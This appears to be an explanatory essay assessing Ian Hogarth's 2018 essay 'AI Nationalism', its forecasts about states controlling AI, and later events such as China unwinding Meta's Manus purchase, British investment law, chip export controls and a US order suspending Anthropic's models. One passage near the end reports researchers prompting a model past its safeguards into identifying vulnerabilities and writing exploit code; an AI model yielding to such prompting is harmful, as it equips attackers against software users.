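# Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" and how its predictions turned out

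## What the essay argued and predicted

Ian Hogarth's June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* is about how machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, affects relations between states. Hogarth, a British technology investor, predicted that continued fast progress would produce a new kind of geopolitics, in which governments treat AI as a source of national power and act to secure it for themselves. He called this AI nationalism. He expected states to back their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers of them, compete for researchers and race one another. Much of the essay explains why governments would feel forced to do this, and much of the rest is about DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought four years earlier.

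Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge and then spent a year in Beijing learning Mandarin. In 2007 he co-founded Songkick, a concert-finding service, and a merger in 2015 let him step back from running it (Thornhill, *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, 2019). By mid-2018 he had invested his own money in more than 30 start-ups, with a focus on machine learning, according to *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018), a slide report he released with another investor, Nathan Benaich, about two weeks after the essay. The essay grew out of nine months of talks to researchers, investors, politicians and officials, so the idea was circulating before he published it. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford had already discussed the idea with readers of his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, when he told them the essay was out.

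### Why governments would act

Hogarth saw three ways in which machine learning could upset the international order. Commercial uses would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested best might end up richest. New weapons and forms of cyberattack might give military supremacy to the country that invested earliest and most heavily. More general AI would speed up science, which he thought might be the most profound change of the three. A state with the best AI might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor. He presented each as an extreme case and gave no probabilities.

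Hogarth compared AI to oil and nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, and governments quickly became and remained the main actors in both. The United States, for example, had 6,800 nuclear warheads and 695 million barrels of oil in its reserve. He expected AI to reach further, since it could affect almost every area of policy. But governments can stockpile oil and warheads, whereas AI in 2018 depended on scarce experts. Hogarth estimated that perhaps 700 people could contribute to the leading edge of research. Most of the expertise was in private companies, which he accepted were ahead of any state. Employees could also oppose government work. Over 4,000 at Google had just protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. If AI depends on a few hundred company employees, it matters a great deal who owns those companies,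 which is why the essay devotes so much space to takeovers.

Hogarth thought China was "way out ahead of everyone else" in national strategy. Its government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It had committed $2 billion to an AI technology park in Beijing, steered companies towards particular fields (Baidu towards self-driving cars, Tencent towards medical imaging), required reviews of data leaving the country and offered foreign researchers incentives to move. It was also investing in semiconductors through a state fund, which Credit Suisse estimated at about $140 billion in total, though the essay's own timeline gives $21.9 billion at the fund's launch in 2014. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, up from 11% a year earlier. China was weakest in chips, and its annual imports of semiconductor products had reached $260 billion, more than it spent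 on oil. Hogarth inferred that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula, which had much larger chipmakers, would become an even greater source of tension between the United States and China.

Most countries had no such base to build on. Hogarth defined a domestic champion as a company that leads the world market in AI and has its headquarters in a given country. He counted seven, all American or Chinese: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. He drew on Kai-Fu Lee's 2017 New York Times article, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, for the consequences. Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who had worked for Google in China, argued that more data makes a better product, which brings in more data, and that the data attracts talent. The United States and China already benefited from this cycle and could tax the winners to support people who lost their jobs. Every other country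 would have to bargain with one of the two and become its "economic dependent", taking welfare subsidies in return for letting the parent country's companies keep profiting from the dependent country's users.

Hogarth called such dependency "a new kind of colonialism" and gave a small early example from March 2018, when Zimbabwe agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to CloudWalk, a Chinese start-up, in exchange for facial recognition technology. The dependency Lee warned of comes from ordinary software, market share and the tax base. It does not require human-level AI, which Lee thought might be hundreds of years off, with no known path to it.

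The same reasoning led Hogarth to an unusually definite forecast that the United States would take no domestic antitrust action against Google or Amazon. Drawing on Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, he observed that the US government had alternately championed the big oil companies and attacked them as monopolies. With China as the rival, he expected it to champion Google and Amazon.

Hogarth also described a feedback loop in which competition between governments speeds up progress in AI, and faster progress gives each government more cause to worry about the others. States were spending far less on AI than companies were. He cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the largest technology multinationals had spent $20–30 billion on it in 2016, while Britain planned roughly £500 million of public money over several years. He asked what would happen if Britain spent something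 closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion, ninety times as much. As a precedent he pointed to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which had no employees in 1941 and more than 100,000 within three years. If governments moved like that, investment in AI could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level. He admitted that more money does not always buy more progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would here, and that the race would bring forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what a human mind can.

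Hogarth thought laboratories would most likely stop publishing certain key research to keep it from terrorists or rogue states. He thought this secrecy might lead to a Cold War dynamic, which would also favor the largest and most established players.

Hogarth quoted at length an objection from Jeff Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, that money and talent cross borders. Between 2016 and 2017, Chinese-backed investments in American start-ups had risen from 19 to 31 and American-backed investments in Chinese ones from 5 to 20, and the South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent. Hogarth accepted all this but believed the economic and military upheaval from AI would be large enough to force states to put their own citizens first. The whole forecast depends on that belief, and he offered little support for it beyond the oil and nuclear parallels. Someone who doubted it could accept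 nearly everything else in the essay and still expect the AI industry to stay mostly commercial and international.

### Nine things a state can do

Hogarth listed the actions open to a government that wants to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how commonly governments had taken them over the previous decade:

1. Fund research and academic institutions that work on machine learning.
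2. Shape standards and regulation to suit the country's own concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital, and so invest in the sector indirectly.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a key customer of domestic champions, as Chinese local and national government had done with SenseTime, a computer vision company.
6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investors from investing in them.
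8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise the key ones.

The first five items on the list help companies, and the last four restrict them or take them over. Hogarth expected "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" within a few years. He was more careful on the point he cared about most, writing that political leaders would *start to question* whether to block acquisitions of key AI start-ups, or perhaps even reverse them. That prediction would come true if a minister raised the question in public. In his summary at the top of the essay, however, he said without qualification that states would block takeovers.

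### DeepMind and the British case

Hogarth thought countries other than America and China could do something useful. The leading companies' computing bills ran to hundreds of millions, which is small next to a government's budget, so Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete directly. Much depended on whether progress needed a handful of exceptional researchers, which would favour Britain and Canada because they had far more top talent than their size would suggest, or a mass of competent engineers, which would favour the biggest countries.

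Britain had DeepMind, "arguably the most important AI lab on the planet". Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, after DeepMind had built programs that taught themselves to play Atari games but before its AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Google confirmed the purchase to the news agency AFP but declined to comment further, so the price comes from press reports. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gives a reported range of $400 million to $500 million, while the £400 million figure matches the Guardian headline in a list of press reports that CBMM (2014), a research centre at MIT, posted that week.

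Hogarth did not fault DeepMind's founders for selling to Google. He thought Google had been an excellent parent company, spending a reported $160 million on the laboratory in 2016. He reckoned that an independent DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018, which would have been hard for a company without revenue. But he found it hard to believe that the sale had not left Britain worse off. He wondered whether Google would now want $5 billion or $50 billion for DeepMind, and doubted that it would sell to Amazon, Tencent or Facebook at almost any price. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should now reverse it by buying DeepMind from Google. He complained that neither party could think about this properly. Conservative MPs kept bringing up British Leyland, the state-rescued carmaker that became a byword for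 failed intervention, while Labour's leaders wanted to nationalise railways, and Brexit was absorbing everyone's attention.

Hogarth left out merger law. Before June 2018 ministers could intervene in a merger only over national security, financial stability or media plurality. According to the UK government's *New merger and takeover rules come into force* (2018), the target also needed a British turnover above £70 million, or else the merger had to give the two companies a quarter or more of the supply of some good or service, with a few exceptions for defence and media. A laboratory with no revenue fails the first test and would not easily have met the second, so ministers in 2014 probably could not have blocked the sale. On 11 June 2018, two days before the essay appeared, the government cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for firms in military and dual-use technology, computing hardware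 and quantum technology, but not in AI. Hogarth named several independent British companies, asked what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent made them a multi-billion-dollar offer, and answered, "At present, nothing." He was about right for most of them, but the new rules probably gave ministers a way to intervene in a sale of Graphcore, which designs processors.

### Predicting nationalism and wanting it

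Hogarth separated what he expected from what he hoped for, and called nationalism "a dangerous path". He borrowed George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism, which Orwell described as devotion to a place and a way of life that one has no wish to force on others, and nationalism, which he described as inseparable from the desire for power. Hogarth favoured what he called AI patriotism, a defensive policy in which a smaller country protects its AI companies without trying to dominate anyone. For Britain this meant investing in and protecting its companies and institutions, so that it would have credible influence when countries settled global questions about AI.

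Hogarth wanted AI to eventually become a global public good, like GPS or the English language, under a non-profit world organisation he described as a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He saw OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, as a step in that direction. He also called for something like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

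Hogarth connected the essay's two halves by claiming that stronger small countries make eventual cooperation more likely, though he gave little argument for this. Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea might use their stronger position to press for shared institutions, but they might equally become four more competitors with their own interests to protect. Orwell's distinction between patriotism and nationalism is also hard to apply from outside, because a government that blocks a foreign takeover looks much the same whether its motive is defence or ambition.

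### What was already happening in June 2018

Some of what Hogarth predicted had begun before he published, as his own timeline shows, so those predictions deserve less credit. In his entry for January 2018, he writes that France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. That month the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said only that he wanted to add AI and data companies to a 2014 decree on strategic sectors, according to Gulf News' *France to vet takeovers of firms in data and AI*. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, confirmed the plan in February and said China and the United States had long done the same, Business Recorder reported. The policy was therefore public when Hogarth published, but not yet law; Jones Day's *Foreign Investment in France* (2018) dates the decree to that November.

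President Trump had blocked the chipmaker Broadcom's $117 billion bid for its rival Qualcomm on 12 March 2018. This was an especially forceful use of investment screening, the government review of foreign takeovers, and one of only five presidential blocks in the history of CFIUS, the committee responsible. It is weaker evidence for AI nationalism than the essay suggests by using it as an example of tension between America and China over chips. Broadcom was a Singapore company with most of its staff in the United States, and the White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited* does not mention AI. *Broadcom's Blocked Acquisition of Qualcomm* (Leiter, Schlager and Vieira, 2018) lists the committee's stated concerns as research cuts that might let China dominate 5G mobile networks, heavy debt, and disruption to defence supplies.

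National plans were the most common sign. In *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, Dutton (2018) counted 17 governments and regional bodies with a strategy by July 2018, starting with Canada in March 2017. In a fuller survey that December, *Building an AI World*, Dutton (2018) listed 18 strategies, of which only half had funding and 15 focused mainly on research or industrial use. The United States had no coordinated strategy. These plans fall almost entirely in the top half of Hogarth's list, so they confirm that governments were interested but do little to test his forecast that governments would turn to blocking and owning.

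### The predictions

The essay has almost no dates beyond "the next few years". Benaich and Hogarth were stricter with themselves in their slide report, where they gave twelve months for a government in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, to block an American or Chinese technology company from buying a machine learning firm worth over $100 million. Taken from the essay and in its own terms, the predictions that events can test are these:

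1. AI policy becomes the single most important area of government policy. This was not the case anywhere in June 2018, and Hogarth proposed no way of measuring it.
2. An accelerated arms race emerges between key countries. He used the phrase mainly as a figure of speech for states competing for relative advantage, with weapons a smaller part of it. Already under way: he traced it back to 2014, so only the acceleration is a forecast.
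3. Governments block foreign takeovers of AI companies, and leaders begin to ask whether to reverse old ones. The blocking was partly under way, with France's announced rule and the Qualcomm order. The reversing was new.
4. Governments block partnerships between their own AI companies and foreign ones. Washington was already considering this in April 2018, under a law on economic emergencies.
5. States nationalise key AI companies. Hogarth never said outright that one would. The prediction follows only from his expecting more activity at the bottom of a list on which this comes last.
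6. States compete for talent. Already under way in China's incentives for foreign researchers, and in Canada, where the national strategy was mostly a plan to train and keep them.
7. No domestic antitrust action materialises against Google or Amazon. This is the easiest of the ten to prove wrong, since one lawsuit would do it.
8. Public spending on AI rises far above its 2018 level. The firm part is that existing budgets would look tiny beside what was coming. The multiple of 10 to 100 was conditional, and he applied it to investment in AI research and commercialisation without separating public money from private.
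9. Some key research ceases to appear in public, to keep it from malicious actors. OpenAI's charter had already announced that it expected to publish less, so the intention was there in June 2018. Benaich and Hogarth's version gives a different motive, geopolitical concerns.
10. The race speeds up AI development and shortens the time to AGI. Fast progress alone would not confirm this, because companies might have moved just as fast without any rivalry between states.

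## How the essay was received, and Hogarth's later views

### How the phrase spread

More people took up the phrase "AI nationalism" than took up Hogarth's argument. In the week the essay came out, Clifford called it a "must read" in his newsletter. He was especially interested in countries without a strong AI industry, which he called "AI client states" because they would have to align themselves with America or China. He disagreed only mildly, thinking that a Labour government under Jeremy Corbyn might take more interest in AI than Hogarth supposed. He was also less hopeful about cooperation, because the Baruch Plan, which Hogarth had offered as a model, had failed.

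Two weeks after the essay, The Next Web's *Expert predicts ‘AI nationalism’ will change geopolitical landscape* (2018) brought the idea to a wider audience but partly reversed cause and effect. It presented AI nationalism as the cause of global instability, whereas Hogarth had argued that machine learning would cause the instability and governments would respond with nationalism. The Next Web also called the United States nationalist partly because Washington had no AI policy and stayed out of talks on a global one, though neither involves a state taking control of an industry.

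Other early readers stayed closer to the original essay. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, a technology executive who had surveyed national AI plans up to August 2018 wrote that the term "AI nationalism" became popular as soon as Hogarth published. In *The birth of AI nationalism* (2019), Spence wrote in the New Statesman, a British political weekly, that the prediction did not seem exaggerated. McInerney, then publishing as Kerry Mackereth, cited the essay in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?* (2021) but misdated it to 2017. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, published a collection of essays called *AI Nationalism(s)*. Amba Kak quoted Hogarth's question about buying back DeepMind in her summary of the collection, and Matt Davies opened his chapter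 on Britain with the same question and called Hogarth's essay "prescient".

By 2024 the phrase was familiar enough for a headline in The Economist, *Machine of the state. Welcome to the era of AI nationalism* (2024). Aaronson (2024), in *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects*, applied it to trade policy. She did not cite Hogarth when she reworked that paper for a journal as *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025). She preferred the term because she thought "AI sovereignty" hides how far the policies favour one nation. Anyone could have combined the two words, so later uses of the phrase are poor evidence that people had read the essay. Its meaning also shifted from something Hogarth expected to something opposed by McInerney, Aaronson and *It's Time to Move Past AI Nationalism*, by the head of a Cambridge research project.

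### What Hogarth did next

In an April 2023 Financial Times article, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth warned that the race could end in human extinction. In 2018 he had expected a race to make AGI arrive sooner, but he had asked only for more research on the risks and had stressed the danger of nationalism. Five years later he wanted to slow the race. The competitors had also changed, from states to a few companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Hogarth had a stake in the outcome because he had invested in more than 50 AI companies.

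Two months later the British government appointed him to chair its new AI taskforce, which had initial funding of £100 million. When ministers announced the taskforce that April, they spoke of giving Britain "sovereign capabilities" in large language models, which is close to what Hogarth had called AI patriotism. Under him the taskforce concentrated on safety, and in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests advanced models, most of them American, for dangerous abilities, but does not protect British companies from takeover. Hogarth had wanted Britain to have credible influence over global decisions about AI, and the institute seeks that influence through expertise, without owning a leading company. Davies, in his chapter for the AI Now Institute, credited it with building technical skill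 inside government but warned that it might end up providing voluntary services to the biggest AI companies.

OpenAI, which Hogarth had praised as a non-profit step towards a global public good, set up a profit-making arm in 2019, with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the board but only about a quarter of the shares. Hogarth's predictions did not depend on OpenAI staying as it was, but his hopes did, because he wanted organisations like OpenAI and DeepMind to lead something like a Baruch Plan for AI. His estimate of what an independent DeepMind would have cost suggests why this was unlikely. A laboratory has to get that much money from investors or a state, and either will want something in return.

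### Whether states have to act

The Russian International Affairs Council article gives a better answer than Hogarth did to the objection that talent and capital cross borders. It argues that cross-border ties push governments towards nationalism. American companies ran laboratories in China, Chinese investors owned shares in Silicon Valley start-ups and thousands of Chinese students attended American universities, so Washington could not keep a technological lead without cutting some of those ties.

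He also admitted that AI's military promise was mostly an expectation, but thought this made little difference because officials start to compete once they expect a decisive advantage, and continue even if the technology disappoints. This is a plausible account of how a race could start, but it would apply to any technology that military leaders found promising, and the author went on to call a third world war the most probable outcome. Spence argued more calmly that companies might produce the breakthroughs, but only states had the resources and legitimacy to use AI across a whole society. His evidence was mostly national strategies and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which show what governments were saying more than what they had to do.

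Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a test of when a state should step in. Jeffrey Ding is the researcher whose objection Hogarth had quoted. He and Allan Dafoe call an asset strategic if companies and armed forces, left to themselves, will not manage it in the way that best serves the country against its rivals. They give a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

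Importance is economic or military usefulness, so freight transport scores higher than high fashion. An externality is a gain or loss that falls on someone other than the people making the decision. Basic research scores high on externality because companies cannot capture all its benefits and so invest too little in it. Nationalization here means how far one country's gain comes at the expense of another, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because its benefits soon reach rival countries.

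Because the factors are multiplied, one low score can outweigh two high ones. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a technology that scores 0.9 for both importance and externality but 0.1 for nationalization scores about 0.08 overall, while one that scores 0.5 on all three scores 0.125. Even nuclear weapons can score low if governments already take full account of their effects.

Hogarth's comparisons with oil and nuclear technology mostly establish that AI is important. They do not show that companies would neglect the national interest, or that the benefits would stay in one country. The test also suggests that "AI" is too broad a thing to protect, because its parts are strategic for different reasons:

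- **Chips** come from few suppliers, so a rival could cut them off, as the British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives in the First World War.
- **Leading AI companies** may be hard to catch once they are ahead, if Lee is right about data and talent. Ding and Dafoe's example of this pattern is aircraft engines, where Chinese firms still lagged despite state support.
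- **Everyday use of AI** is more like the railways, which benefited the whole American economy. Here a government would gain more by encouraging adoption than by blocking takeovers.

High stakes may force a government to act, but it can still misjudge which assets are strategic. Ding and Dafoe found that American officials made consistent mistakes in identifying them during the rivalry with Japan in the 1980s and 1990s.

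Davies doubted that states were in charge of AI. In his AI Now Institute chapter, he wrote that Silicon Valley has far more say than the British government in how AI develops in Britain. Hogarth also thought companies were ahead of governments in 2018, but the two differ over whether governments could take control later. The best evidence that governments can take control would be one of them overruling a leading company on a sale, a partnership or the release of a model.

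### Whether the race is real or mostly talk

McInerney argues that talk of a race is dangerous in itself. Her main example is a 2021 report in which America's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that the country "must win the AI competition". Drawing on work by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, she argues that belief in a winner-takes-all contest encourages unsafe development and mutual suspicion, and perhaps cyberattacks or attacks on the other side's researchers.

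She then asks why fear of China spreads so easily. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Europeans treated their machines as proof that they were more civilised than the people they colonised. Later, "Yellow Peril" stories presented Asians as a threat to Western civilisation and Asian labourers as machine-like. McInerney thinks these old ideas turn a competition over technology into a clash of civilisations, which is harder to settle because neither side can change what it is. She also condemns the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs and calls concern about its surveillance urgent.

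Her argument about safety is easier to check than her argument about history. She shows that the new language resembles the old, but not that officials would have acted differently without it. Little of this fits Hogarth, who admired China's strategy, had lived there and wrote of his "enormous respect and affection" for both China and America. He also called nationalism dangerous, both in his opening summary and near the end. But he placed a long timeline headed "Key events in the arms race so far" between the two warnings, and a reader could easily remember the race better than the warnings.

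*The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the race is between companies rather than countries. American and Chinese firms are competing for market share, so one company's gain is nearly another's loss. Their home countries are in a different position because they can all gain from AI, as they did from electricity. Hogarth's definition of an arms race allows for shared gains, since he wrote that the value of AI depends only *partly* on being ahead of a competitor, but his extreme cases of national supremacy do not.

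Hogarth thinks high stakes produce a race between governments, while McInerney thinks talk of a race helps to produce one. Both would expect governments to race, so evidence that they are racing would not settle the dispute. It would help to know whether officials changed their policies in response to what a rival had built or only to what people were saying about the rival.

### Whether smaller countries gain by protecting their companies

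Hogarth's main recommendation was that countries like Britain should protect their AI companies. Aaronson thinks such policies can enrich one country at others' expense. She calls them "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, a term the economist Joan Robinson used for attempts in the 1930s to save jobs at home by manipulating tariffs and currencies. Today's versions include keeping foreign firms out of subsidised computing, requiring local suppliers and restricting exports of chips. Her extreme example is the United States, which has tried to deny China chips, data and capital at the same time.

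Aaronson expects the damage to spread. Companies with fewer foreign competitors may innovate less and charge more. Targeted countries retaliate, and Beijing has already told state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Poorer countries have to pay the few leaders for AI services, and even Germany cannot match the biggest spenders. She concludes that AI nationalism mostly helps countries that already have the largest technology firms. She acknowledges that her evidence on innovation is mixed. Some studies find that competition from Chinese imports increased innovation in Europe, while another finds that it reduced it in America. She also notes that most countries have not adopted such policies.

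Hogarth's distinction between patriotism and nationalism does not address Aaronson's objection, because she judges a policy by its effects, whatever its intent. A foreign company denied a British subsidy loses just as much if the motive was defensive. Hogarth and Aaronson agree that smaller countries risk becoming dependent on the leaders in AI. Hogarth wants them to build up their own companies, while Aaronson wants open competition under rules that countries negotiate.

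Davies, who had called the essay prescient, still thought Hogarth's question about DeepMind was "misframed". He doubted that the company had ever been truly independent, since American venture capital had been involved from early on and DeepMind gave access to computing power as one reason for selling to Google. Hogarth had acknowledged investors from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong, and ideally wanted DeepMind to become an international non-profit. Davies also noted that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers fell from 7.2% to 1.9% when DeepMind was excluded. This supports both men's arguments, because it shows how narrow British AI was and how much of it had depended on a company that Britain let Google buy.

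The Bennett School says the race metaphor harms "middle powers", meaning every rich or middle-income country except America and China, by making them think they must pick a side. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so no country can make everything AI needs. The school advises governments to find out where they depend on foreign suppliers, support open-source models, enforce competition law and buy from domestic companies where that builds useful skills. It praises Vietnam for backing its flagship technology company, FPT, while encouraging talent and data to cross its borders. These recommendations are close to AI patriotism, and Hogarth also listed government purchasing. The main difference is that he was readier to consider blocking takeovers and foreign investment.

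ai@cam (2026), another Cambridge group, points to a cheaper course. It argues that recent progress has come from combining existing models, and that most of the value over the next decade will come from the institutions that use them. A country could then prosper without building a leading model, provided that foreign companies and governments kept letting it use theirs. Hogarth did not think smaller countries should count on that. He expected them to press for international cooperation once they were stronger, but the Bennett School (2024) predicted that the pursuit of digital sovereignty would lead governments to prefer deals between two or three countries to wider agreements.

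## Did governments take control of AI companies, deals and models?

Governments moved from funding AI towards controlling it, as Hogarth forecast, though they often used tools he had not listed. In April 2026 China ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of an AI company. Less than seven weeks later the United States forced Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to withdraw its two most capable systems. No government has nationalised a leading AI company.

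### The takeover that China reversed

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. The agent runs on Western companies' language models, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). The company began in Wuhan and Beijing. When it unveiled its agent in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, China's best-known AI laboratory. That summer Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move got it around both American limits on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad.

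On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, which paid about $2 billion and promised that no Chinese ownership would continue. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Fortune (2026) reported that officials noted the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders from Singapore to Beijing. It questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the commission prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it, without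 giving reasons.

Meta's acquisition of Manus was the first completed deal that China had ordered companies to unwind under its 2021 rules on foreign investment and national security, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Officials had also looked at other laws, but export and data rules give them no power over who owns a company, and a merger case would have taken longer and required them to publish their reasons. The order referred to the Manus "project" and named no company, which O'Melveny takes as a sign that Beijing was disregarding Manus's registration in Singapore.

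Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations, but by June it had cut all operational and data-sharing ties, as Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. By early September Manus was running independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The Manus case is the clearest success among Hogarth's predictions. He had written only that political leaders would start to question whether to reverse acquisitions, and a little under eight years later a state reversed one. He was imagining Britain taking DeepMind back from Google four years after the sale. Instead, China, which he had already called far ahead of everyone in strategy, reversed the Manus deal within four months. China also had power over Manus's founders that Britain never had over DeepMind's.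 Manus has no frontier model (one among the most capable in existence), so China kept a popular product and some good engineers, which is less than Britain would have gained with DeepMind.

In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to undo its 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, an app it had merged into TikTok. His stated concern was Americans' personal data, not AI. ByteDance kept the app for years afterwards.

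### What Britain can now block

Britain has since acquired most of the powers Hogarth found missing. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company doing sensitive work in any of 17 sectors, including AI. Ministers can then block the deal, attach conditions or, if it has already gone through, undo it. The Act has no turnover threshold, so it covers laboratories with no revenue, and a sale like DeepMind's would now probably need approval. But the Act covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020, so ministers could not use it to undo DeepMind's sale.

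They have used these powers sparingly, clearing well over nine in ten notified deals without a full review. They first blocked a deal in July 2022, when they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell most of a Welsh semiconductor plant.

Buyers from friendly countries have faced less resistance. In 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore, and the American investment firm Thoma Bravo bought the cybersecurity company Darktrace for about $5.3 billion. Hogarth had worried about both British companies in 2018. Ministers could have intervened in both sales but chose not to. Britain's best-known interventions have kept technology from China, which is a narrower aim than keeping companies under British ownership.

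Nvidia's failed bid for Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, is weaker evidence for AI nationalism than it first appears. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, offered $40 billion in September 2020. SoftBank had owned Arm since 2016, so the sale would have replaced one foreign owner with another. British ministers intervened on national security grounds in April 2021 and later ordered a deeper investigation into security and competition. The companies abandoned the deal before ministers decided either question.

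The better-developed case against the deal was about competition. Many of Nvidia's rivals build their chips on Arm's designs, and regulators feared that Nvidia would restrict their access to those designs. The US Federal Trade Commission sued on those grounds in December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. An American regulator helped stop an American company from buying a major technology asset, which is nearly the opposite of what a government backing its national champions would do.

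### Chips, money and partners

Hogarth identified chips as China's weakest point, but the nine state actions he listed did not include export controls, which became the main American policy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it expected to refuse most applications. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

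The second Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, but by August it was allowing them in return for 15% of the revenue. That December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, while Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits. These deals are hard to reconcile with treating chips as a strategic asset, since a government that thought a chip would decide the balance of power would probably not allow its sale in return for a share of the revenue.

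A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 also bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems, including those for military use and any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, roughly the scale of a leading model in 2023. Investors must report stakes in some smaller projects. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025. In May 2026 the law firm O'Melveny still described American policy as tightening on both chips and investment, despite the H200 decision.

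Hogarth's list was about keeping foreigners away from a country's AI companies, whereas these American policies are meant to keep chips and capital from a rival's companies. In 2018 Washington was considering a ban on partnerships with Chinese companies, which would have fitted his list better, but no general ban followed. The controls have still made many such partnerships impractical, and Washington has put pressure on partners in third countries. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

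### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut down both models for all customers, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

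The reported trigger was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

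The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies, Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic didn't keep these commitments or if circumstances changed, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

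The order is very strong evidence of state power, because a single letter removed Fable, a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) called the order the most significant American intervention so far in an AI company's operations. The order also affected OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government had approved. Davies's doubt about whether states are in charge of AI now looks much weaker, at least for the United States, where the companies are based.

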